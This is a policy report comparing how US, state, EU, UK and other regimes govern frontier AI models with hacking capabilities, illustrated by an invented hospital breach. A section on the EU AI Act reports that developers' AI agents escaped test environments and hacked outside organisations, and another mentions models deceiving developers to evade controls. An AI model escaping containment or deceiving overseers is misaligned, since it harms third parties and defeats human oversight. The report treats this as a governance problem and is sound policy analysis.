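A grid operator in an allied country that needs the widest tier of Anthropic's vetted access already has to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

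### Testing before release in the United States

The United States usually takes a much gentler approach than the June order, with CAISI testing models under agreements with their developers. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had opposed guardrails.

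The May agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. CAISI cannot demand a model from a company that declines or delay a release.

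On 2 June President Trump added a second route by executive order, described in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to design classified tests of models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and government can choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

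Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement. He relied on export law rather than the executive order, so the requirement did not formally contradict the order. But a developer invited to take part in the review now knows what the government can do if it is unhappy. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the review is.

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangements. On 4 August they were still reviewing a draft at a meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the meeting ended without an announced agreement.

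Publishing the test would show foreign governments what the United States worries about and let developers train their models to pass it or to stay just under the threshold. But while the test is secret, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike, a concern that is hard to dismiss after June.

Even a well-run version of this process might have missed the June problem, because the classified tests measure what a model can do. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards held; nobody disputed that Mythos 5 could hack. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

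Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction did not end publication entirely. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, reports that the new framework leaves out Chinese models. The omission would matter little for an open-weight model, which CAISI can download and test without anyone's consent.

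### Congress and the states

No federal statute yet requires a developer to test a model for hacking skills before releasing it. The draft Great American AI Act, which appeared in June, combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks the ban on state laws would make it harmful overall.

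In July the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that increase with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one with similar audit and reporting duties, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

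California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

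The California law also requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This summer's break-ins by developers' own models may not have counted as critical safety incidents. Most categories of such incidents require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent copies a company's customer records could fall outside all of these categories.

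New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so both states rely heavily on publicity and on developers' reluctance to break their published commitments.

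### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

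Developers then have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect its weights and the hardware that holds them. They do not need approval before release.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The definition of cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically.

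Each signatory to the Code decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and reports to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too. The Code does not set a level of hacking ability at which a model must not be released, so officials can challenge a developer's reasoning but have no common limit to apply.

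The Code exempts signatories from its security standard for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that every strong open-weight release reduces the number of closed models the standard protects.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the initial list. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how they do so.

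The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally hear the company before it acts, so it is unlikely to shut a model down within hours.

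### Does the research exemption cover escaped agents?

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other organisations. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by October how they contain and test their models.

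Some lawyers make a serious argument in the companies' defence that the AI Act does not cover the tests, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

The Commission could make two replies based on the Act's text. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the duty to reduce systemic risk mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its use. The first reply is weaker than it sounds because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the developers thought they were running a simulation. The second seems stronger, but a company could answer that the duty applies only to developers whose models the Act already covers.

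The result may differ between the two companies because OpenAI's attack involved a research prototype, while Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which it has sold to customers. The exemption for work done before a model's release would not cover any of those tests that Anthropic ran after the release.

Timing is another obstacle. Both companies made their main disclosures in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. Although the duties had applied for a year by then, a company could object that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have an easier case if it found that weak containment had continued into the autumn.

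### Britain's voluntary approach

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It depends on developers' cooperation, and so far the largest American developers have given it early access in return for skilled testing. AISI also publishes many of its results, which let outsiders follow the capability gap described earlier. Classified American tests would not have allowed this.

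This arrangement is weak because either side can end it. A developer under commercial pressure could shorten the testing period, and AISI could object but not prevent it.

The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Until Parliament passes one, a developer can ignore AISI's findings without breaking any British law on frontier models.

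International commitments are no firmer. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Reaching a developer abroad

The regimes differ most when the developer is foreign and publishes its weights.

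| Regime | Trigger | What officials can see | What they can compel | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A national-security decision by the Commerce Department | What the company discloses in talks or a licence application | A licence before any foreign access | Little reach, since published software is largely exempt |
| US pre-release testing | The developer's consent | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Nothing | Can test the published weights |
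| California law | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million revenue | Risk plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own plan | Covered if large enough, but hard to enforce |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Risk plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure, with higher fines for repeat violations | As in California |
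| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documents, test results and the model itself | Risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Covered, but officials can't recall copies |
| AISI in Britain | The developer's consent | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Nothing | Can test the published weights |

The American order in June worked because Anthropic ran the servers. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in Beijing, and people who have the model's weights can run it without Moonshot's servers. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, by two analysts at Georgetown University, concludes that access controls can only be temporary. Woodward and Rogoyski cite American restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software.

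The EU has the strongest legal basis for imposing requirements on developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, putting a model's weights on a public website for download counts as placing the model on the market. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. If K3.1 Pro qualifies as one, Moonshot must run the same tests and report incidents in the same way as Anthropic.

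That claim would be hard to enforce. The Commission could order the model off the EU market, and European companies that build products on it would probably comply, but criminals with a copy would not. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, and it would be capped at €15 million if Moonshot's turnover is below €500 million.

European rules also place few obligations on people who modify the model afterwards. The guidelines generally treat someone as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who removes the safeguards and republishes the weights would not take on the developer's duties.

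## How could responsibility be divided once the capability is widespread?

Most of the duties described so far depend on the developer being able to see what its users do. When an attacker runs an open-weight model, no developer can see that use, and prevention falls mainly to the companies that write software and the organisations that use that software. Many of those organisations have little money or staff for this work.

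### What a good division would do

A common principle in law and economics assigns the duty to prevent harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. For an attack on an unpatched server, that is usually the server's owner. But the owner can act sensibly only if it knows which of the server's many flaws are dangerous, so whoever has that information should have duties too.

Someone also has to pay for general robustness. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that too little is spent on it because the benefits are small and spread across many people, while the cost falls on a few. A hospital that secures its network also protects the clinics connected to it, but the clinics don't share the cost.

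Finally, a duty should still work when the attacker has downloaded the model, a test that many duties fail even if they do well on the others.

### A breach at a hospital

In this invented example, a security firm with vetted access to a closed model finds a serious flaw in a patient-records system. It tells the software maker the same day. The maker releases a patch on day 40. On day 60, criminals use the flaw to break into a hospital that has not installed the patch and encrypt its records. The hospital diverts ambulances for nine days and loses $10 million.

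Installing the patch would have cost perhaps $20,000 in testing and a night of downtime, which was worth paying if the chance of an attack through this flaw was above one in 500. But if the hospital received 150 patches over those 60 days, installing them all with the same care would cost $3 million, so it would need someone to tell it which few matter most. The firm knew from the first day how easily an attacker could use this flaw, and the maker knew who its customers were, but the hospital could not have known about the flaw until day 40.

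In the closed-model version, the criminals have stolen a login from a second approved firm. Their requests for an exploit look like that firm's normal work, so the filters don't block them, but the developer can see the requests and close the account. In the open-weight version, the criminals run Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers, where Moonshot can't see their requests.

Attackers can combine several models, which lets them carry on if they lose access to one. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial firms in late September and early October, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that runs penetration tests by itself. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track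 hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6 from the American company xAI.

### Leaving access to developers

Anthropic and OpenAI already decide who gets their less restricted models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, calls the general idea "differential access", or shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches. They can promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Even the strictest approach gives defenders priority so they can prepare for attackers with similar tools.

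In the closed-model version of the hospital breach, only the developer might catch the criminals while they are still writing the exploit. But a voluntary programme does not oblige it to look, or to warn the hospital if it finds something. If the second firm has an exemption from data retention, the developer may have no stored requests to search afterwards. In the open-weight version, the only effect of vetting is that it helped the first firm find the flaw.

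Some of the best criticism comes from supporters of differential access. In their IAPS memo *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that developers choose their partners without seeing classified intelligence about threats. Developers also concentrate on finding flaws, while hospitals and utilities struggle to repair them because their systems have to run all day. Every partner given a model is another place from which someone could steal access. According to an article in Lawfare, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences at the organisations that most need them.

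The hospital supports this criticism. A vetted firm found the flaw in good time, and the patients were no safer for it.

### State licensing and a shared accreditation body

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to decide who may use which models. They sort AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning, and anyone could download its models. The second is for research and business, with identity checks that tighten as the models become more capable. The third covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use these, through services that log their activity and can cut off their access, and developers could not publish the weights.

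A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

If Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a teaching aid, the model might score 1 for its declared use. But it would probably score 3 for capability because of its results on simulated attacks, so it would still belong in the third tier.

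Toh and Jain also express breadth of access as a number between 0, where nobody has access, and 1, where anyone can download the model anonymously. The permitted maximum is the broadest access that keeps expected risk within a limit the regulator chooses. It falls as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain do not say how to measure the risk, which is the hardest part, so regulators would have to work that out themselves.

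In the closed-model version of the breach, licensing would help investigators trace the stolen login, because the developer would have a legal duty to identify users and keep records. In the open-weight version, licensing helps only if a regulator could have stopped Moonshot from publishing. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway. They claim only that their system would make such releases rarer and more costly.

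Critics also worry that licensing favours established companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* warns that American AI policy tends to confuse national security with protecting them. A company with a compliance department can get a licence more easily, and one that already holds a licence gains from a slow process. The export order of June also showed that a government can use such power quickly and on weak technical grounds.

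An independent body could take some of these decisions away from both governments and developers. Toh and Jain recommend one to certify the tiers, with an international body setting standards as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for internet protocols. A weakness in the plan is that developers lack the incentive that makes manufacturers follow internet protocols without being forced to. A computer that ignores the protocols can't communicate with other computers, whereas a model works perfectly well even if its developer ignores the access tiers.

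The proposed body would certify models, but a similar one could accredit defenders for all developers at once, so the firm in Lisbon would not have to apply to each developer separately. In the hospital example, the second firm would report its stolen login to the accrediting body, which could suspend the firm's access with every developer within hours. Without such a body, criminals cut off by one developer could try the firm's login at another.

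The main objection to a shared accreditation body is that a criminal who tricked it once would get access to every developer's less restricted model, so developers would still need to do their own monitoring. The body would also have no influence over people who run a model on their own machines, because they need no accreditation.

### Guaranteed access for allies and essential services

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access on behalf of federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agreements would cover future models as well as current ones, so these organisations would not have to renegotiate after each release. In return, the government would help secure the model weights and the sensitive records the work produces, such as lists of flaws in federal networks.

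They also want the agreements to include cheaper models, since Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. They compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. Anthropic has since cut the price of its strongest model by about two thirds. If small models cost the same as before, it is now about eight times as expensive as they are, which still matters to a hospital that wants to scan its systems every week.

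Allied countries have a different problem because they depend on a foreign government's decisions. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that AISI had received Mythos and that Anthropic had offered it to the EU after talks, while most of the world had no access. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies negotiate guarantees, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a reserve, and pool resources with their neighbours.

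A guarantee from Anthropic would not have kept its models available in June, because the US government ordered them shut off. Only a promise from the government would help, and a later administration could break it.

Guaranteed access would not have saved the hospital in either version. By day 60, the flaw was known and the patch existed, so another tool for finding flaws would have added little. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's proposal is more useful for this case. They want national laboratories, developers and operators to build AI systems that recommend other protections when an operator can't install a patch, such as disconnecting a server from the internet. They also want CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to publish such advice for flaws in its catalogue of known attacks. That would help later victims, but if this hospital was the first, the flaw would not yet have been in the catalogue.

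### Liability backed by insurance

The senators who want developers to pay for hacking by their AI agents are relying on the cost to change how developers behave. Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available to cover the damage, and insurers would have a reason to demand better security because they would have to pay for breaches.

In the closed-model version, the hospital could sue the second firm for losing its login and the developer for failing to notice. Each would blame the other, and both would point out that the hospital had left a patch uninstalled for 20 days. The court could at least examine the developer's logs. If insurance were compulsory, the hospital could collect more from a five-person firm than the firm's own assets would cover.

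In the open-weight version, the criminals are unknown, Moonshot is in Beijing, and there may be no evidence connecting the attack to a particular model. The hospital can rely only on its own insurance. If its policy pays up to $5 million, the hospital must cover the other $5 million, and the insurer may pay less if the policy required prompt patching.

A shared fund could pay victims without proof of which model the attacker used. American nuclear operators work partly this way, as each buys insurance and all contribute if one has an accident too large for its own cover. But the nuclear industry has only a few operators, all licensed. Anthropic and OpenAI would pay into an AI fund and Moonshot probably would not, so the companies that supervise their users would pay for attacks made with models nobody supervises. Taxpayers could contribute instead, but then the fund would do little to encourage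 caution.

Insurers also need reliable estimates of future losses, which are hard to make when attackers' tools change every few months. The optional AI exclusions in American policies suggest that some insurers would rather avoid the risk.

### Duties on software makers and operators

In their June 2026 call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told boards and executives that cyber risk was their responsibility and no longer just a technical matter. They asked leaders to make sure controls would work during a real attack, and said secure design and secure default settings "must become standard practice". They also recommended strong sign-in methods, regular reviews of who can access critical systems, and breach rehearsals, while conceding that none of this advice was new.

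Much of it would have helped the hospital against either attacker. Keeping the records system off the open internet would have reduced the danger even before day 40, while no patch existed. Well-tested backups might have cut the disruption from nine days to two. Monitoring might also have detected the attack, since Britain's NCSC observed in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, although that was before Mythos Preview appeared.

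The software maker could have done more by installing updates automatically or by telling its customers plainly that this patch was urgent. Requiring it to write the patch faster would have had a limited benefit. A faster patch leaves less time for someone else to find the flaw independently, but hospitals would still take just as long to install it. If the patch had come out on day 30, anyone who compared the old and new code could also have started on an exploit ten days earlier.

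A private warning might have closed part of the gap before day 40. Mengesha wants the AI industry to borrow from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, where organisations agree on emergency plans in advance and permanent bodies coordinate the response. Under such a plan, the maker could have told hospitals to disconnect the system without revealing the flaw. However, warning more hospitals would have made the warning more likely to reach a criminal.

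Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but someone has to make sure the patches work on fragile, understaffed systems. Ji and Lohn think the government should collect and share information about threats and lead the response to attacks, as it traditionally has. Instead it cut CISA's resources, and AI companies took over some of the work. Those companies have some reason to help, but they answer to shareholders rather than the public.

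Advice and legal duties do not give a hospital the engineers to carry them out. A regulator that fined a hospital $1 million for slow patching would leave it with less money for security. Public funding could avoid that. Suppose 20 small hospitals shared a team of engineers that cost $1 million a year, or $50,000 each. The team would pay for itself if it prevented one $10 million breach every ten years. A government could pay the share of any hospital that could not afford it, and then hold all 20 to the same standard.

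The money would have to continue every year, long after public alarm about a particular model had faded. Governments are often bad at paying for that kind of maintenance. Hospitals might also spend less of their own money on security, so the funding would need firm conditions.

### Conditions on open-weight models

A government can set conditions on who releases an open-weight model, who hosts it, or who buys products built on it.

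In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel favour shared standards for release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 to test it further, and trained a version to carry out malicious tasks. It then published gpt-oss because it judged the model not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable tests. Özcan and her co-authors want stricter conditions for more capable models, and perhaps weights that only verified users can download. Whether a release is safe would also depend on how well prepared society is at the time.

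This last idea suggests a mild condition, which is to delay releasing the weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within 11 days of launching it. If it had offered the model only through its own service for 90 days, software makers could have used that time to search their code for flaws. But a rival in another country could publish first, so Moonshot would have a commercial reason to refuse.

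The Chinese government is best placed to impose such a condition, since many of the strongest open-weight developers are in China. If publishing weights counts as an export, the controls the government proposed in October on AI malware generators and tools for finding flaws could stop a release before anyone downloads it, which no foreign government can do. But K3.1 Pro is a general coding model, so Moonshot could argue that it falls into neither category. The rules would cover nearly every strong coding model if read broadly and almost none if read narrowly.

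Websites that host models could remove dangerous versions. Özcan and her co-authors count thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. Taking those down would make little difference in the hospital case, because K3.1 Pro, as released, refused none of AISI's tasks. Imposing conditions on companies that rent out computers may work better. K3.1 Pro is too large for a personal computer, so the criminals had to rent servers from a provider that has payment records and could check customers' identities. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly wants governments to concentrate on cloud services and identity systems, where people use the models. Such conditions will become less effective as cheaper hardware runs equally capable models, and criminals can already lie about who they are or rent from careless companies.

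Most American proposals concern buyers. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers kept buying because it was cheap, even though a House committee had warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin.

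Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They also want an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. In September, a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026).

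These measures address a real problem, but not the hospital's. A list of models would help a hospital discover that its scheduling software contains one that behaves unexpectedly. A ban on buying Kimi would not stop a criminal from using it. The ban could even weaken the defence by leaving a hospital that can't afford Mythos with fewer tools. The chairmen recognised this danger earlier in their investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* says American defenders should not have to choose between expensive or restricted US models and Chinese ones.

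Large American technology companies resisted broad restrictions on Chinese models in July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). They have a commercial interest in cheap models, but so do hospitals. A ban would burden defenders little once the American alternative is available, but before then they may have nothing affordable to switch to.

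### Who acts, reports and pays

The table shows how each arrangement, on its own, would apply to the hospital. Existing laws would add some duties under every arrangement. For example, a European hospital would have to report the breach under NIS2, but the software maker might not have to report anything because it patched the flaw before anyone exploited it.

| Arrangement | Who must act | Who must report | Who pays | If the attacker uses an open-weight model |
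|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run vetting | Nobody, though the developer can close the account | Nobody | Hospital | Nobody can act except the hospital and the software maker |
| State licensing | Developer, under the regulator's rules | Developer, to the regulator | Hospital | Nobody acts or reports, unless a regulator can block publication |
| Shared accreditation | Accreditation body suspends the second firm | Second firm, to the body | Hospital | Nobody acts or reports |
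| Guaranteed access | Government secures access for the hospital | Nobody | Government for the model, hospital for the loss | No change |
| Liability with insurance | Nobody directly, though insurers can set conditions | Hospital, to its insurer | Insurers of whoever is at fault | Hospital and its own insurer |
| Duties with public funding | Software maker warns customers, hospital patches and prepares | Both, to the authorities | Government for prevention, hospital for the loss | No change |
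| Conditions on open-weight models | Nobody | Nobody | Hospital | Developer, host or cloud company acts, but the hospital still pays |

Only guaranteed access and the duties on makers and operators work equally well in both versions, and guaranteed access would not have prevented this breach. The larger gap is in the payment column. Every arrangement except liability leaves the hospital with the $10 million loss, and liability helps little once the attacker downloads the model. A public fund for victims could fill that gap. It might pay in full only if the hospital had met its security duties, to avoid rewarding neglect.

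### If repair can't keep pace

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for prioritizing resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling some products.

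They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Testing before release scores low on these criteria. The June order against Anthropic, which seems to have come after they wrote, meets all three.

Their practical argument, which is close to Toner's, is that controls on release depend on a single barrier, and AI has no ingredient as hard to get as enriched uranium. To keep dangerous models scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If someone then found a cheaper way to train a model, the barrier would fail, and the damage would be worse if nobody had invested in defence.

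Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. They have been freely available for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet.

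The fuzzing precedent fits software makers better than hospitals. Google can run a fuzzer on its browser and ship the repair to everyone, but a hospital can't rewrite its records system and may be afraid to restart it. A fuzzer also goes no further than causing a crash, whereas K3.1 Pro can carry an attack through a whole simulated network. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list hospitals, schools and power grids among the places at real risk. They want expert testing and bug bounties for these places, and they accept that restricting access may help for a short time.

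People who want to prevent some releases also point to the same weak organisations. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them, and hospitals still have to install the patches that exist. Attackers' tools are improving much faster than defenders are patching. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. On that measure, a hospital that reviews its defences once a year would face tools eight times as capable by the next review.

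The House chairmen add a more specific warning. In September, an American developer reported, either to them or publicly, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared only five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at the time. In July, open models had been furthest behind in exploit writing. Özcan and her co-authors conclude that, without much better safeguards and preparation, each new open release is an uncontrolled experiment on the public.

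Slow repair is a strong reason to want fewer dangerous releases, but it does not make them preventable. The US government can stop Anthropic, but Zhipu published its model despite being on a US trade blacklist. Resilience still helps when repair is slow, because it includes backups, isolated networks and quick recovery, which limit the damage from unfixed flaws. The case for resilience is weaker politically. Kapoor and Narayanan say that it needs many agencies and legislators to work together, and that the US government is bad at this. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience the most neglected defence. If governments won't pay for it, hospitals will be protected neither by resilience nor by limits on releases.

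Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of release controls to say exactly where they would stop. Toh and Jain would withhold the weights of systems at or near the frontier. If the frontier is defined by the best closed models, K3.1 Pro would drop out of the top tier as newer models appeared, and the ban would only delay the release of its weights, which Kapoor and Narayanan might accept. If the threshold is a fixed level of hacking ability, the ban is permanent and has to cover more developers every year, as Toner warned.
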